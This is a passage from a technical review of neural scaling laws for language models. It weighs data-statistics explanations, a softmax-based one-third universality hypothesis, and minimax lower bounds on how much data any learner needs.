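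The hypothesis gives the limit a definite form but not yet a reliable exponent, and the estimate of s may well be the weak point. The estimate comes from a compression program, which has to learn the regularities of a text as it goes, so the length of the compressed file depends on the program's inefficiency as well as the text's entropy. The 0.8 therefore partly reflects how quickly that program learns. The true s could be lower, which would raise the cap. Hilberg's original figure was 0.5, which would allow exponents up to 0.5, but he based it on passages of at most about 100 symbols.

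It also applies only to data and, less securely, to model size. Dębowski represents compute by an entropy too, but calls the justification for this more fragile. He knows of no full derivation of the scaling law for compute from the statistics of text.

### Predicting the slope from text

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* gives a formula that predicts a language model's data exponent from two measurable properties of the text. None of the formula's parameters are fitted to the learning curve.

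One property is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls as context grows. H_n is the entropy of the next token given the previous n tokens, and the theory assumes that the gap between H_n and its final value shrinks as n^-γ. This is a form of Hilberg's hypothesis, with γ in place of 1 − s. The other property is how fast correlations between tokens fade with distance. For each distance n, the researchers tabulate how much more or less often each pair of tokens occurs n places apart than it would by chance. They assume that the table's largest singular value, which measures the strength of its strongest pattern, falls as n^-β.

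Frequencies estimated from D tokens have random sampling errors of about 1/√D, so a correlation of strength n^-β is detectable only once D exceeds roughly n^(2β). D tokens therefore reveal correlations up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)). In the theory, this distance is the longest context the model can usefully draw on. A model that uses this context well has a loss of about H_n, with n equal to that distance. Its reducible loss scales as n^-γ, so the data exponent is γ/(2β).

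The model may also use the tokens within its horizon imperfectly. If the resulting extra loss falls as D^-δ, the overall exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). The formula γ/(2β) therefore applies only to models that learn quickly enough within their horizon for the horizon to limit their loss.

The tests used TinyStories, a collection of short stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers on subsets of both collections and LLaMA-style transformers on TinyStories. They tuned each model for the lowest loss and checked whether larger ones did better, to ensure that the amount of data was what limited performance. This avoided confusing the effect of more unique data with the effect of more training steps, a problem in single-pass training.

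| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy exponent γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Correlation exponent β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted data exponent γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured exponent, first five points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured exponent, longest fit | 0.149 to 0.175 (twelve points) | 0.147 to 0.161 (eight points) |

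The measured ranges are 95% intervals. On TinyStories, the formula predicts that ten times the data extends the horizon by a factor of about 3.7 and cuts the reducible loss by about 35%. The agreement is good for a formula with no free parameters, though the TinyStories slope becomes shallower as the fit includes more data. The theory does predict that the formula will fail once the horizon nears a model's maximum context length.

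In a second test, the researchers examined the loss at each context length n separately. If the theory is right, multiplying each loss by n^γ and dividing the amount of data by n^(2β) should make all the curves coincide, and they mostly did. The researchers also checked the assumption of quick learning and found that, for contexts of up to 12 tokens, the loss approached its final value faster than the overall curve fell, as the formula requires.

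Several details weaken the result. Nobody can count how often every long context occurs, so the researchers estimated γ from the losses of trained models, using short contexts where more data had nearly stopped helping. Different architectures gave consistent values, which suggests that γ is a property of the text, but the central estimate for WikiText uses only three points. For LLaMA-style models on TinyStories, the curves coincided best with a β of about 0.65. With that value, the formula would give an exponent of 0.25, well above the measured range.

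The evidence also comes from only two datasets, TinyStories and WikiText. The data view predicts a different slope for each. A rival account attributes the exponent to the softmax function, which these networks use to turn their outputs into probabilities, and predicts the same slope for every text. The first five points support the data view's prediction, but the intervals from the longest fits overlap. Texts with predicted exponents much further apart would provide a stronger test.

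The horizons in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can accept contexts of over 100,000 tokens. In WikiText, the correlations follow a different power law beyond about 32 tokens. If this happens in larger datasets too, the theory implies that the slope will change as the horizon grows, so a single exponent won't describe the whole curve.

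### Which learners the prediction binds

The entropy part of the derivation applies to any predictor that uses only the previous n tokens. But H_n describes a predictor that already knows the language, so it doesn't depend on the amount of training data. Only the correlation part involves training data. It assumes that a learner can't use tokens at a given distance until its training data shows a detectable correlation between pairs of tokens that far apart.

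Some learners do worse than the formula predicts. A model that counts sequences of n tokens needs examples of each sequence, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with n. Its horizon may reach further back while it still uses the nearer tokens poorly. The researchers expect shallow networks and kernel methods to fail similarly.

A learner might also do better, because it could have other ways to learn how distant tokens matter. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an artificial grammar. A starting symbol expands into two symbols, each of those into two more, and so on for four levels, producing a sequence of 16 tokens. In one experiment, each level had 16 possible symbols, and each symbol had four equally likely expansions. The task was to predict the last token from the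 others.

The transformers behaved as the correlation argument predicts. To use a part of the sequence one level further away in the tree, they had to detect a weaker correlation between visible tokens, which took 16 times as much data. Each further level cuts the reducible loss to a quarter, so their scaling exponent was 1/2.

Convolutional networks had an exponent of 1 on the same data. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position in the sequence, and the grammar uses the same expansion rules at every position on a given level. Once the network has learned in one place which pairs of tokens come from the same hidden symbol, it can recognise that symbol everywhere. It can then correlate the last token with the hidden symbols themselves, and these correlations are stronger. Each further level takes only four times as much data. A hundredfold increase in data would cut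 the transformer's reducible loss by a factor of about 10 and the convolutional network's by a factor of about 100.

Cagnetta and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the convolutional network's faster learning, its simpler optimiser and its local connections alone. A transformer trained with the same optimiser kept its original slope. A network with the same local connections but separate filters at each position matched the convolutional network at first, then fell back to the transformer's slope, so the shared filters were responsible for the faster learning at the later stages.

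The grammar's statistics correctly predicted the transformer's exponent in this experiment, so in that sense the exponent came from the data. But it was not a limit on learning, since a convolutional network had twice the exponent on the same sequences. The data fix an exponent only for learners that extract information in a particular way. The convolutional network did better because it had prior knowledge of the grammar. The researchers matched its layers to the grammar's levels, and its shared filters build in the correct assumption that the rules are the same everywhere. No one can give a network that learns English nearly as much prior knowledge.

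It is unknown whether natural language allows a similar shortcut. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* suggests that many deep architectures may form a universality class, meaning that they share exponents but differ in their details and coefficients. On ordinary text, this class might even include convolutional networks. The paper first describes its result as an apparent fundamental limit on language models, but then cites the convolutional networks as a reason for doubt and says that an undiscovered class could have larger exponents.

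Power laws in the data may not be necessary for power-law learning. The same paper cites experiments in which networks had power-law scaling curves on artificial data, such as random walks on graphs, that contained no explicit power law. The data could still set the slope in other cases, because different mechanisms may operate on different data. But these experiments make finding a power law in both a text and a learning curve weak evidence that one causes the other. The numerical match on TinyStories and WikiText is stronger evidence, but so far it covers only transformers at small scale.

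## The view that machinery shared by today's networks sets the shape

The slopes measured on TinyStories and WikiText are well below those of large language models, whose exponents for data and model size are both close to one third. Liu and Gore doubt that the details of the text have much to do with that number. Their position paper traces the exponents to three mechanisms that current language models have in common, and gives the loss as

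L = c_τ/τ^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ + L0

Here τ is training time, m is the network's width (how many numbers it uses internally to represent a token), ℓ is its depth (the number of layers) and L0 is the irreducible loss. The text, the architecture and the optimiser can change the coefficients c_τ, c_m and c_ℓ, but they should not change the exponents. This would explain why so many designs have parallel curves, because they share the machinery that sets the slope and differ in the details that set the height. Liu and Gore call the idea neural scaling universality and present it as a hypothesis that is worth exploring but not yet fully verified.

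### Softmax and training time

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. If one token is almost certain to come next, the model should output a peaked distribution, with nearly all the probability on that token. Softmax can produce such a distribution only if the logits are far apart. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions* that training pushes the logits apart more and more slowly, and that this produces the power law.

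They derive the exponent in a single-layer toy model. A fixed "teacher" network assigns probabilities to 128 possible outputs, and a "student" of the same design learns to match them. If the student already ranks the outputs correctly and only the overall scale of its logits, β, still has to grow, it is nearly right wherever the teacher's top output has a clear lead. It is still inaccurate on near-ties, where the gap between the top two outputs (before multiplying by β) is less than about 1/β, because it splits its probability between them.

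If near-ties of every size are about equally common, the share of inputs that still cause trouble is proportional to 1/β, and so is the loss. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss falls as β grows, is proportional to 1/β². Gradient descent increases β at a rate proportional to the gradient, so dβ/dτ ∝ 1/β². The solution is that β grows as τ^(1/3), and the loss therefore falls as τ^(-1/3). Halving the loss means doubling β, which takes eight times as much training. (Training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so at a constant learning rate it is proportional to the number of steps.)

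The derivation requires a peaked target, some inputs where the top two outputs nearly tie, and a β that is large but still far below the teacher's scale. With flat targets, the loss falls exponentially rather than as a power law. Liu and colleagues argue that text is peaked enough. If the logits for 32,000 tokens were random, they would need a standard deviation of about 6.9 to match the predictability of text, and the peaked regime starts at about 4.6. The power law holds only between these two values, which is a narrow range, and in the toy model it is clear only when they are much further apart. But 6.9 is a lower estimate, and the logits for real text are not random.

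The evidence from real models is better than this estimate suggests. Pythia is a family of open language models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. Liu and colleagues evaluated four Pythia models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and fitted the later part of each loss curve with a power law plus a constant. The exponents were all close to one third. After they subtracted each model's constant, the four curves nearly coincided when plotted against τ, and matched less closely when plotted against the number of steps. OLMo 2, a more recent open family, gave similar exponents.

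The Pythia logits at first spread apart at about the rate the derivation predicts, but then they stop, while the loss keeps falling along the same curve. Liu and colleagues think the later gains come from weights changing direction instead of growing. They saw the same thing in the toy model when they added weight decay, which shrinks the weights at every step, but they could not derive the exponent for that case.

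Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) filled part of this gap in *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*. They solved a version in which every input has a single correct answer and the student must also find the right direction, using a stream of fresh examples. Late in training, only examples near the boundary between two answers still affect the student, and the loss again falls as τ^(-1/3). The share of wrong answers also falls as τ^(-1/3) when the learning rate is fixed, but this exponent comes from the noise of individual examples, which keeps the student's direction slightly off.

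They found the same mechanism in a simpler classifier trained with squared error. Softmax may therefore be less essential than Liu and colleagues suggest. The slow learning seems to come from training a smooth output function to give all-or-nothing answers.

### Width and depth

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) explains the width term by the number of features a network has to represent. A feature is anything about a text that helps with prediction, and the network represents each one as a direction in a space of m dimensions, where m is the width. At most m directions can be at right angles to one another, so a network with more than m features has to let them overlap, which is called superposition. Whenever the network reads one feature, it then also picks up a little of the others. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap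 of 1/m, so doubling the width halves this interference.

In Liu and colleagues' toy model, the loss was inversely proportional to width for a wide range of feature frequencies, but only when superposition was strong, meaning that the network represented all the features. When the network represented only the most frequent features cleanly, the loss depended on how common the missing ones were, as in the data view. So both accounts of the size exponent can be right, but for different networks. All four families of open language models that Liu and colleagues examined showed strong superposition.

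This view explains the effect of depth by averaging. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that most layers of a language model make similar small adjustments for most of the data, rather than building on one another to go from words to phrases to meanings. If the layers make partly independent errors, averaging over ℓ layers divides the independent part of the squared error by ℓ.

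Liu and Gore also consider networks whose layers follow a smooth path in small steps. The loss in such networks would fall as 1/ℓ³, but 1/ℓ fits better. They acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the 1/ℓ law, and they don't explain why the layers end up averaging.

### The one-sixth law for compute

Liu and Gore derive the compute-optimal frontier from these three terms. A transformer has about 12m²ℓ parameters. At a fixed parameter count, a network that is 1% wider must be about 2% shallower, which lowers the width term by 1% and raises the depth term by 2%. Their combined loss is therefore lowest when the width term is twice the depth term, or m/ℓ = c_m/(2c_ℓ). This ratio doesn't depend on size, so width and depth both grow as N^(1/3), and the combined loss falls as N^(-1/3).

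Next comes the data. If each training step uses new text, and the batch size and learning-rate schedule stay comparable, the number of tokens D is proportional to τ. The training term then becomes c_D/D^(1/3), and

L = c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3) + L0

Because the exponents are equal, the loss at a fixed compute budget is lowest when the two terms are equal. That happens at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N = (c_D/c_N)³. N and D therefore grow in proportion, which gives the C^(-1/6) frontier.

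Halving the reducible loss thus takes twice the width, twice the depth and 8 times the data. Doubling both width and depth multiplies the parameters by 8, so compute rises 64-fold. At the optimum, the data, width and depth terms are in the ratio 3:2:1. With the coefficients that Liu and Gore fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, a network with a width of 4,096 and 64 layers has about 13 billion parameters and should train on about 470 billion tokens. Its data, width and depth terms are 0.140, 0.093 and 0.047 nats.

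### How well the formula fits

Liu and Gore tested the formula on Pythia, on 245 of Hoffmann and colleagues' results and on Farseer, an independently trained family of models. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and adjusted only the coefficients and the irreducible loss. The curves match the data closely, but this is a weak test because adjusting the other constants can compensate for a wrong exponent. Over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes, a curve with an exponent of one quarter and a lower irreducible loss can match a curve with an exponent of one third at both ends and differ from it in between by less than 4% of the initial data term.

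The fits with free exponents are more informative. Liu and Gore made some of them as checks, and Liu reports another in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, a blog post that combines the three source papers.

| Fit with free exponents | Training time or data | Width | Depth | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 0.333 | 1 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Pythia, four models | 0.31 to 0.37 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
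| Hoffmann and colleagues, 235 results | 0.34 ± 0.01 | 0.87 ± 0.06 | 0.97 ± 0.20 | not tested |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, about 200 results with the lowest loss | 0.30 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.08 | 1.2 ± 0.3 | not tested |
| Farseer, 324 results | 0.349 ± 0.009 | inseparable from depth | inseparable from width | 0.30 ± 0.01 |

These results are close to the theory, though some differ from it by two or three times the stated error. The choice of results also matters more than one would expect from the error bars. The two fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' data use largely the same runs, yet their data exponents differ by four times the stated error of either.

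The formula should hold only for large, well-trained models, so leaving out early or undertrained runs is reasonable. But Liu and Gore chose how many to drop by minimising the uncertainty of a fit that already assumed their exponents, which removed 80 of the 404 results for Farseer.

The width and depth terms have the least support. For Pythia, Liu and Gore fitted c_m, c_ℓ and L0 to the final losses of six models, and they acknowledge that the range of sizes makes this part less conclusive. In the Farseer models, width is exactly proportional to depth, so those data can be used to test only the combined size term. Hoffmann and colleagues' runs cover more shapes, but the error on the depth exponent is still about 20%.

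The compute law appears to fit very well by comparison, with an R² of 0.9995 on Hoffmann and colleagues' data. The fit uses seven points on the frontier, and Liu and Gore assumed the one-third exponents when they located each point.

### Changing only the data, or only the machinery

The two views make different predictions about controlled changes. If the data determines the slope, training the same network on different data should change the slope. If softmax determines it, the slope should stay the same on different data but could change with a different output function or loss function.

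In the one-layer model of training time, Liu and colleagues first gave the teacher's weights a power-law spectrum, so that some directions mattered much more than others, and varied its exponent from 0 to 2. They then did the same with the inputs. The loss settled into the one-third law each time, and only its coefficient changed. Next they removed softmax and trained the student to match the teacher's logits by squared error. The loss now fell exponentially when all input directions had equal variance. With a spectral exponent of 2, it fell roughly as τ^(-1/2), as the theory for linear models predicts. So in this model, the data affect the slope only when softmax is removed.

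The second change involved more than machinery, because it also gave the student access to the teacher's logits. Real text records only which token came next, so language models can't get the faster curve just by switching to squared error.

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for depth in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity in Attention*. Transformers also use softmax inside attention, to decide how much weight each earlier token gets. The model was given a list of inputs with their labels and had to predict the average label of the two inputs most similar to a new one. With softmax attention, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank roughly as 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the number of layers, for every data spectrum they tried. With linear attention, which has no softmax, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers, at a floor that depended on the spectrum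 and was about 18 times higher in one case.

On the easier task of copying the label of one matching input, the linear model followed a power law in depth whose exponent depended on the data. The softmax model solved the task with a single layer, so it had no power law in depth.

The result supports the averaging account less than it might seem to. The researchers built averaging into the main softmax model, where every layer makes a prediction from the same unchanged context and the network averages these predictions. They saw similar signs of a 1/ℓ law when they let the layers update the context. The linear and softmax models also differed in normalisation and in which tokens could exchange information. Three of the four researchers worked on the earlier papers too, so the result isn't an independent check.

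Independent work by Kühn and colleagues suggests how the two views might fit together. When they gave the inputs a power-law spectrum, the early part of the curve became longer, but the later decay remained consistent with an exponent of one third. They then considered a collection of separate sub-tasks with power-law frequencies, much like Hutter's list of items. In this setting, the exponent of the overall error is the smaller of one third and Hutter's α/(1+α). Rare sub-tasks dominate the error if α is below 0.5, and the slow training of each sub-task dominates if α is above it.

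Data with a lighter tail of rare patterns would better distinguish the two views than data with a heavier tail, which could lower the exponent on either view. A lighter tail should raise the exponent above one third if only the data matter, but not if the training mechanism also imposes a ceiling. None of these experiments makes that comparison with a language model on real text.

Existing measurements on text do not fit easily with the softmax account. Transformers trained on TinyStories and WikiText use softmax, yet their data exponents were between about 0.13 and 0.2, below one third. Liu and Gore suggest that such exponents belong to an early stage of training, before the model's outputs become peaked, and that the slope later steepens to one third. On TinyStories the slope became shallower with more data, although those models were small and the data view offers another explanation for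 the change.

Another explanation is that the experiments measured different things. On TinyStories and WikiText, the amount of unique text limited the loss, and more training steps would not have helped. The one-third law describes a shortage of steps, so Liu and Gore expect that developers could lower the loss by reusing good data. But the two exponents can't both hold indefinitely for the same networks and the same text. If the best reducible loss these networks can reach with D tokens falls as D^(-0.19), a single-pass curve that falls as D^(-1/3) must eventually reach that limit and then fall more slowly.

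### An exponent that belongs to one family of methods

If softmax and gradient descent fix the exponent, then the exponent is a property of one family of methods, and a limit on all learning could have a different one. In Liu and colleagues' derivation, the student already ranks every output correctly, so multiplying its logits by a large number would remove most of the remaining loss at once, without new data. The τ^(-1/3) curve reflects how slowly gradient descent increases the scale of the logits. It does not measure how much a better learner could learn from the same examples.

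In Kühn and colleagues' model, even the learning-rate schedule changes the exponents. If the learning rate falls as the inverse square root of the number of steps, the exponent for the error rate rises from 0.33 to 0.42, while the exponent for the loss drops to 0.17. Faster-falling schedules bring the error exponent closer to 0.5 without reaching it, and if the learning rate falls too fast, learning stalls. Even an exponent of 0.5 would mean slower improvement than theory predicts for a Bayes-optimal learner, so on this artificial problem gradient descent improves more slowly than the limit allows.

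A better exponent on a toy problem doesn't guarantee a better one for language. In a blog post, Liu speculates about what that would take, using calculations for networks that nobody has built. If layers built on one another so well that a fixed depth was enough, the loss would fall as C^(-1/5). If a model could first narrow the vocabulary to a few relevant tokens, its target would be less peaked and training might converge exponentially, giving C^(-1/3). Both together would give C^(-1/2), and halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute instead of 64. Liu has no proposal for overcoming the width term and is less confident about the faster training, since the model would in effect still be searching the whole vocabulary.

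Some people are certain that architectures with much better exponents and coefficients exist. They regard today's successful designs as closely related, since all are large feedforward networks whose built-in assumptions stop mattering at fairly small scales, provided that signals and gradients pass through without exploding or vanishing. They are confident partly because some designs that researchers had dismissed later worked after modest repairs or at larger scale. For example, deep stacks of fully connected layers became competitive once researchers added normalisation.

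Cases in which old designs catch up with the same curve are good evidence that current designs resemble each other, which weakens the argument that only a universal limit could give them similar curves. But none of these cases shows a design following a steeper curve. The belief that a steeper curve is possible also assumes that a search over learning methods would find something outside the family of current designs.

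## How much data any learner needs

A proven bound that holds for every learner would show how steep a scaling curve can be. Statisticians have derived such bounds for many artificial problems, and in some of them the limit is a power law that neural networks can match. But each bound depends on what information about the problem the learner is given in advance, so none applies directly to natural text.

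### Proving a bound on every learner

Nobody can test every possible learning method, so the proofs use the amount of information in the data. Suppose the true function is picked at random from M functions, any two of which differ substantially. An accurate enough estimate would identify the true function, because it would be closer to that function than to any other candidate. So if the data contain too little information to identify the function, the estimate must often be far off, whatever method produced it.

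By Fano's inequality, the probability of picking the wrong function from M candidates is at least 1 − (I + log 2)/log M, where I is the information the data carry about the choice. With 2^20 candidates, or about a million, identifying the right one takes 20 bits. If the data carry at most 9 bits, every learner picks wrongly at least half the time, since 1 − (9 + 1)/20 = 1/2.

The next step is to bound I. If each label includes Gaussian noise with variance σ², and two candidates have a root-mean-square difference of h, one example provides at most about h²/(2σ²) nats for telling them apart, and n examples provide at most n times as much. Candidates that are close together are hard to distinguish, but confusing them adds little error. The best bound therefore comes from the largest h at which the learner still cannot tell them apart.

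*Characterizing the minimax rate of nonparametric regression under bounded star-shaped constraints* (2024) states the balance in general form. The squared error is at least of order ε², where ε is a distance at which the logarithm of the number of well-separated candidates exceeds a multiple of nε²/σ². This lower bound rises with the number of functions the learner has to allow for. The proof picks the true function at random and bounds the average error, so the bound also applies to the worst-case error, which is at least as large.

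### Smooth functions

In the classical example, the learner knows only that the target function is smooth. Its smoothness s is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded, and d is the number of input variables. With n training examples, the minimax rate for the squared error is n^(-2s/(2s+d)).

*Black-Box Assisted Regression* (2026) derives the lower bound from functions made of small bumps. The proof divides the input space into a grid with m cells along each side, or m^d cells in total, and each cell either contains a bump or doesn't. A bump of width 1/m can be only about m^(-s) high without breaking the smoothness condition. The number of possible patterns is exponential in m^d, even after the proof discards patterns that are too similar, so identifying the right one takes about m^d nats of information. The data provide about n times the squared height, or n·m^(-2s). The two are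 equal when m is n^(1/(2s+d)). At this grid size, the learner can't reliably tell which bumps are present, and its squared error is about the square of a bump's height, which is n^(-2s/(2s+d)). Classical smoothing methods reach this rate, so it is the limit for this class up to a constant factor.

The rate gets worse quickly as the number of inputs grows. With s = 2 and 10 inputs, the exponent is 4/14, so halving the error takes about 11 times as much data (2^3.5). With 100 inputs, the exponent is 4/104, and halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data (2^26).

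Language models do much better than this. With Hoffmann and colleagues' data exponent of 0.28, halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text, which is roughly the increase needed for a smooth function of ten inputs. But a language model's input is a context of thousands of tokens. The comparison is loose, because language models minimise a different loss, but the difference between ten inputs and thousands is very large. Text must have a lot of structure beyond smoothness, and a bound for all smooth functions of that many inputs can't explain the shape of the scaling curves.

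More specific knowledge about the function lowers the limit. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) compares several assumptions, such as that only a few inputs matter, or that the function is a sum of parts that each use a few inputs. If only d of p inputs matter, finding out which ones adds an error of order only d·log(p/d)/n. *Sparse Nonlinear Regression* (2015) makes a stronger assumption, that the output depends on a weighted sum of a few inputs. The squared error in the weights then has a lower bound that falls as 1/n and rises only logarithmically with the number of candidate inputs. With ten relevant inputs, going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises the bound by a factor of about 1.7.

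| What the learner knows in advance | Error falls as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth function (s = 2) of 100 inputs | n^(-1/26) | 67 million times |
| Smooth function of 10 inputs | n^(-2/7) | 11 times |
| Smooth function of 3 unidentified inputs out of 100 | n^(-4/7) | 3.4 times |
| Sum of smooth functions of one input each | n^(-4/5) | 2.4 times |
| Function of a weighted sum of a few inputs | n^(-1) | 2 times |

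The table leaves out the data a learner needs to find the relevant inputs, an amount that soon becomes small. All five limits are power laws, but their exponents range from 0.04 to 1.

### A teacher network with strong and weak features

Smoothness poorly describes most of what neural networks learn. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) calculates the Bayes-optimal error for functions whose features are ranked from strong to weak, a structure closer to how the data view describes text.

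The data come from a "teacher" network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k units. Each input is a list of d independent Gaussian numbers. Each hidden unit projects the input onto its own direction, called a feature, and applies a fixed curved function such as tanh. The directions are random and at right angles to one another. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus noise of variance Δ. The weight of feature i, called its strength v_i, is proportional to i^(-β), with β above 1/2.

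The Bayes-optimal student is given the curved function, the strengths and the amount of noise, so only the directions are unknown. It averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighting each by its probability given the n training examples. No learner can have a lower average squared error on this problem, however much computation it uses.

Nguyen and Barbier's derivation isolates one feature at a time. After the student subtracts its best prediction of what the other features contribute, its remaining uncertainty about them acts like extra noise. If ε is the student's error, the signal-to-noise ratio for feature i is

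(n/d)·v_i²/(Δ + ε)

We divide the amount of data by d because a direction consists of d unknown numbers. The student can learn the feature only if this ratio exceeds a threshold that depends on the curved function. Below it, the data contain essentially no information about the feature's direction.

The threshold is sharp because of a competition between fit and numbers. Let q be the overlap between a candidate direction and the true one, from 0 for unrelated directions to 1 for identical ones. Candidates with a larger overlap fit the data better, but there are far fewer of them in a space with many dimensions. For small q, the gain in fit grows only as q³ or more slowly, while the penalty for rarity grows as q²/2. Slightly aligned candidates therefore never win. As the data accumulate, the overlap stays at zero and then jumps to a substantial value. (The cubic gain requires a function without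 a quadratic component, a condition that all odd functions meet. The student can estimate any linear component separately.)

If we ignore constants, feature i passes the threshold when (n/d)·i^(-2β) exceeds 1, so the number of learnable features, k_c, is of order (n/d)^(1/(2β)). Each learnable feature contributes an error of order d/n, as is usual when estimating d numbers from n noisy examples, so together they contribute k_c·d/n. The features beyond k_c contribute the sum of their squared strengths, which is of order k_c^(1−2β). This is the same size as the learnable features' contribution, so the total error is of order k_c·d/n.

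If β is 1 and n/d is 10,000, the student can learn about 100 features and its error is of order 100/10,000, or 0.01. With a hundred times as much data, it can learn about 1,000 features and its error is of order 0.001. The exponent is 1/2 here and 1 − 1/(2β) in general. Once the student has learned all k features, more data only refine them, and the error falls as 1/n.

The exponent matches that of Hutter's memorising learner if squared strengths replace his item probabilities. Here, though, a learner that generalises can't do better, because the directions are random and knowing the strongest features gives almost no information about the weaker ones.

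Close up, this limit falls in steps, with error dropping as each new feature becomes learnable. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in language models, where the overall curve is smooth but individual tokens are learned in concentrated episodes. However, those episodes occur over training time, so they may reflect the optimiser rather than the amount of data.

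### How far to trust the calculation

Nguyen and Barbier call their derivation heuristic. They assume that the uncertainty about the other features behaves like independent Gaussian noise, that each of the teacher's features hardly overlaps with the student's estimates of different features, and that each feature's overlap settles to a predictable value. They prove the second assumption only for features of equal strength. Researchers have proved similar steps for simpler models, but not for networks whose number of features grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

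They checked the formulas with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws random samples of teachers that are plausible given the data. In networks with 200 inputs and 100 hidden units, the measured overlaps and errors agreed well with the predictions. But a sampler that starts from a random point could take exponentially long to find the right region, so they started it with the first k_c features already set to the teacher's true directions. The simulations therefore don't test the predicted number of learnable features.

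The power law in this limit also comes from the power law that Nguyen and Barbier assumed for the strengths. If the strengths fall exponentially, k_c grows only logarithmically and the error falls almost as fast as 1/n. If they are all similar, no feature is learnable until n is of order k·d. Nguyen and Barbier cite the spectra of natural images and the frequencies of words as motivation for a power law, but note that neither directly measures the importance of features. Any exponent between 0 and 1 can be produced by choosing a suitable β. A β of 0.75 would give one third, as in large language models, but this match means little until someone measures β in text independently.

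The result changes more drastically when Nguyen and Barbier give the teacher a second hidden layer. The student then learns nothing until n is of order k₁·d, where k₁ is the width of the first layer. With much more data than that, its error falls as k₁·d/n whatever the feature strengths, so the exponent is always 1 and the ranking of features affects only the coefficient. Every feature in the second layer depends on the whole first layer, so the student has to estimate all of the first layer's weights. This calculation is also heuristic, but it suggests that the link between feature strengths and the exponent may not hold in deeper problems. Applying the one-layer exponent to language would therefore require explaining why text resembles the one-layer teacher.

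### Networks that reach the limit

To test whether practical learners follow the limit, Nguyen and Barbier used Adam to train student networks on data from a teacher with 100 features and 200 inputs. The students were not given the strengths, so they had to learn them along with the directions. Each student made 10,000 passes over its training set, so there were far fewer unique examples than training steps. Nguyen and Barbier averaged the results over nine runs.

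Students whose width was near k_c reached the predicted exponents, 1/2 at first and 1 later. With a lot of data, though, about the weakest 5% of the features stayed unlearned, and the error fell somewhat more slowly than 1/n. The cause could be a higher threshold for efficient algorithms or the training settings, and the experiments don't distinguish between the two.

Students as wide as the teacher did worse when data were limited, because they used their spare units to fit features that the data could not reveal. But their curves were steeper than those of the best-sized students over part of the range, because they started from a much higher error and had more room to improve.

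Nguyen and Barbier conjecture that Adam has a higher threshold for learning a feature than the optimal one. If Adam's threshold is a constant multiple of the optimal threshold, Adam needs a fixed multiple of the data and keeps the optimal exponent. This would supply the missing step in the argument for a common limit. The conjecture is plausible for this problem, but nobody has proved it.

Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026) give firmer proofs for a related family of problems in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*. The outputs they study are sums of functions of a few hidden directions, whose strengths again fall as a power law, k^(-γ). They keep the number of directions fixed while the number of inputs and examples grows, which makes rigorous proofs possible. Their functions are even (the same for x and −x), whereas Nguyen and Barbier's main examples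 are odd. The Bayes-optimal error in recovering the directions, with each direction weighted by its squared strength, falls first with exponent 1 − 1/(2γ) and later with exponent 1. The k-th direction becomes detectable when n/d is of order k^(2γ).

A simple spectral method reaches this optimum, up to a constant factor. It gives each example a weight that increases with its output, then builds a weighted matrix of how the inputs vary together. If outputs tend to be larger when an input lies far along a hidden direction, the weighting stretches the matrix in that direction. The directions that can be detected from the data then appear as eigenvectors with clearly larger eigenvalues than the rest. The method works without knowledge of the functions or γ. In tests with 2,000 inputs, ten directions and a γ of 1, the slope changed near the predicted point, where n/d was about 100.

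This method can serve as the first of two steps in training a neural network. Half the examples are used to estimate the directions, and the network's hidden units become random combinations of those directions. The other half are used to fit the output weights by ridge regression, a form of least squares that penalises large weights. Defilippis and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction error falls at the same rate as the optimal error for recovering the directions. Their optimality theorem covers only recovery of the directions, so it doesn't rule out a learner that predicts better. The procedure also differs from ordinary training, although they argue that the spectral step resembles the first steps of gradient descent on a slightly modified loss.

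Wide networks can also reach the optimal exponent if something keeps them from fitting noise. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses weight decay for this in two simple kinds of network, and part of its analysis is heuristic. With the best amount of weight decay, the error falls with the same exponent, 1 − 1/(2γ), which matches an older minimax rate for linear regression with power-law coefficients. If the weight decay is too weak, the error follows this curve at first and then rises as the networks begin to fit the noise.

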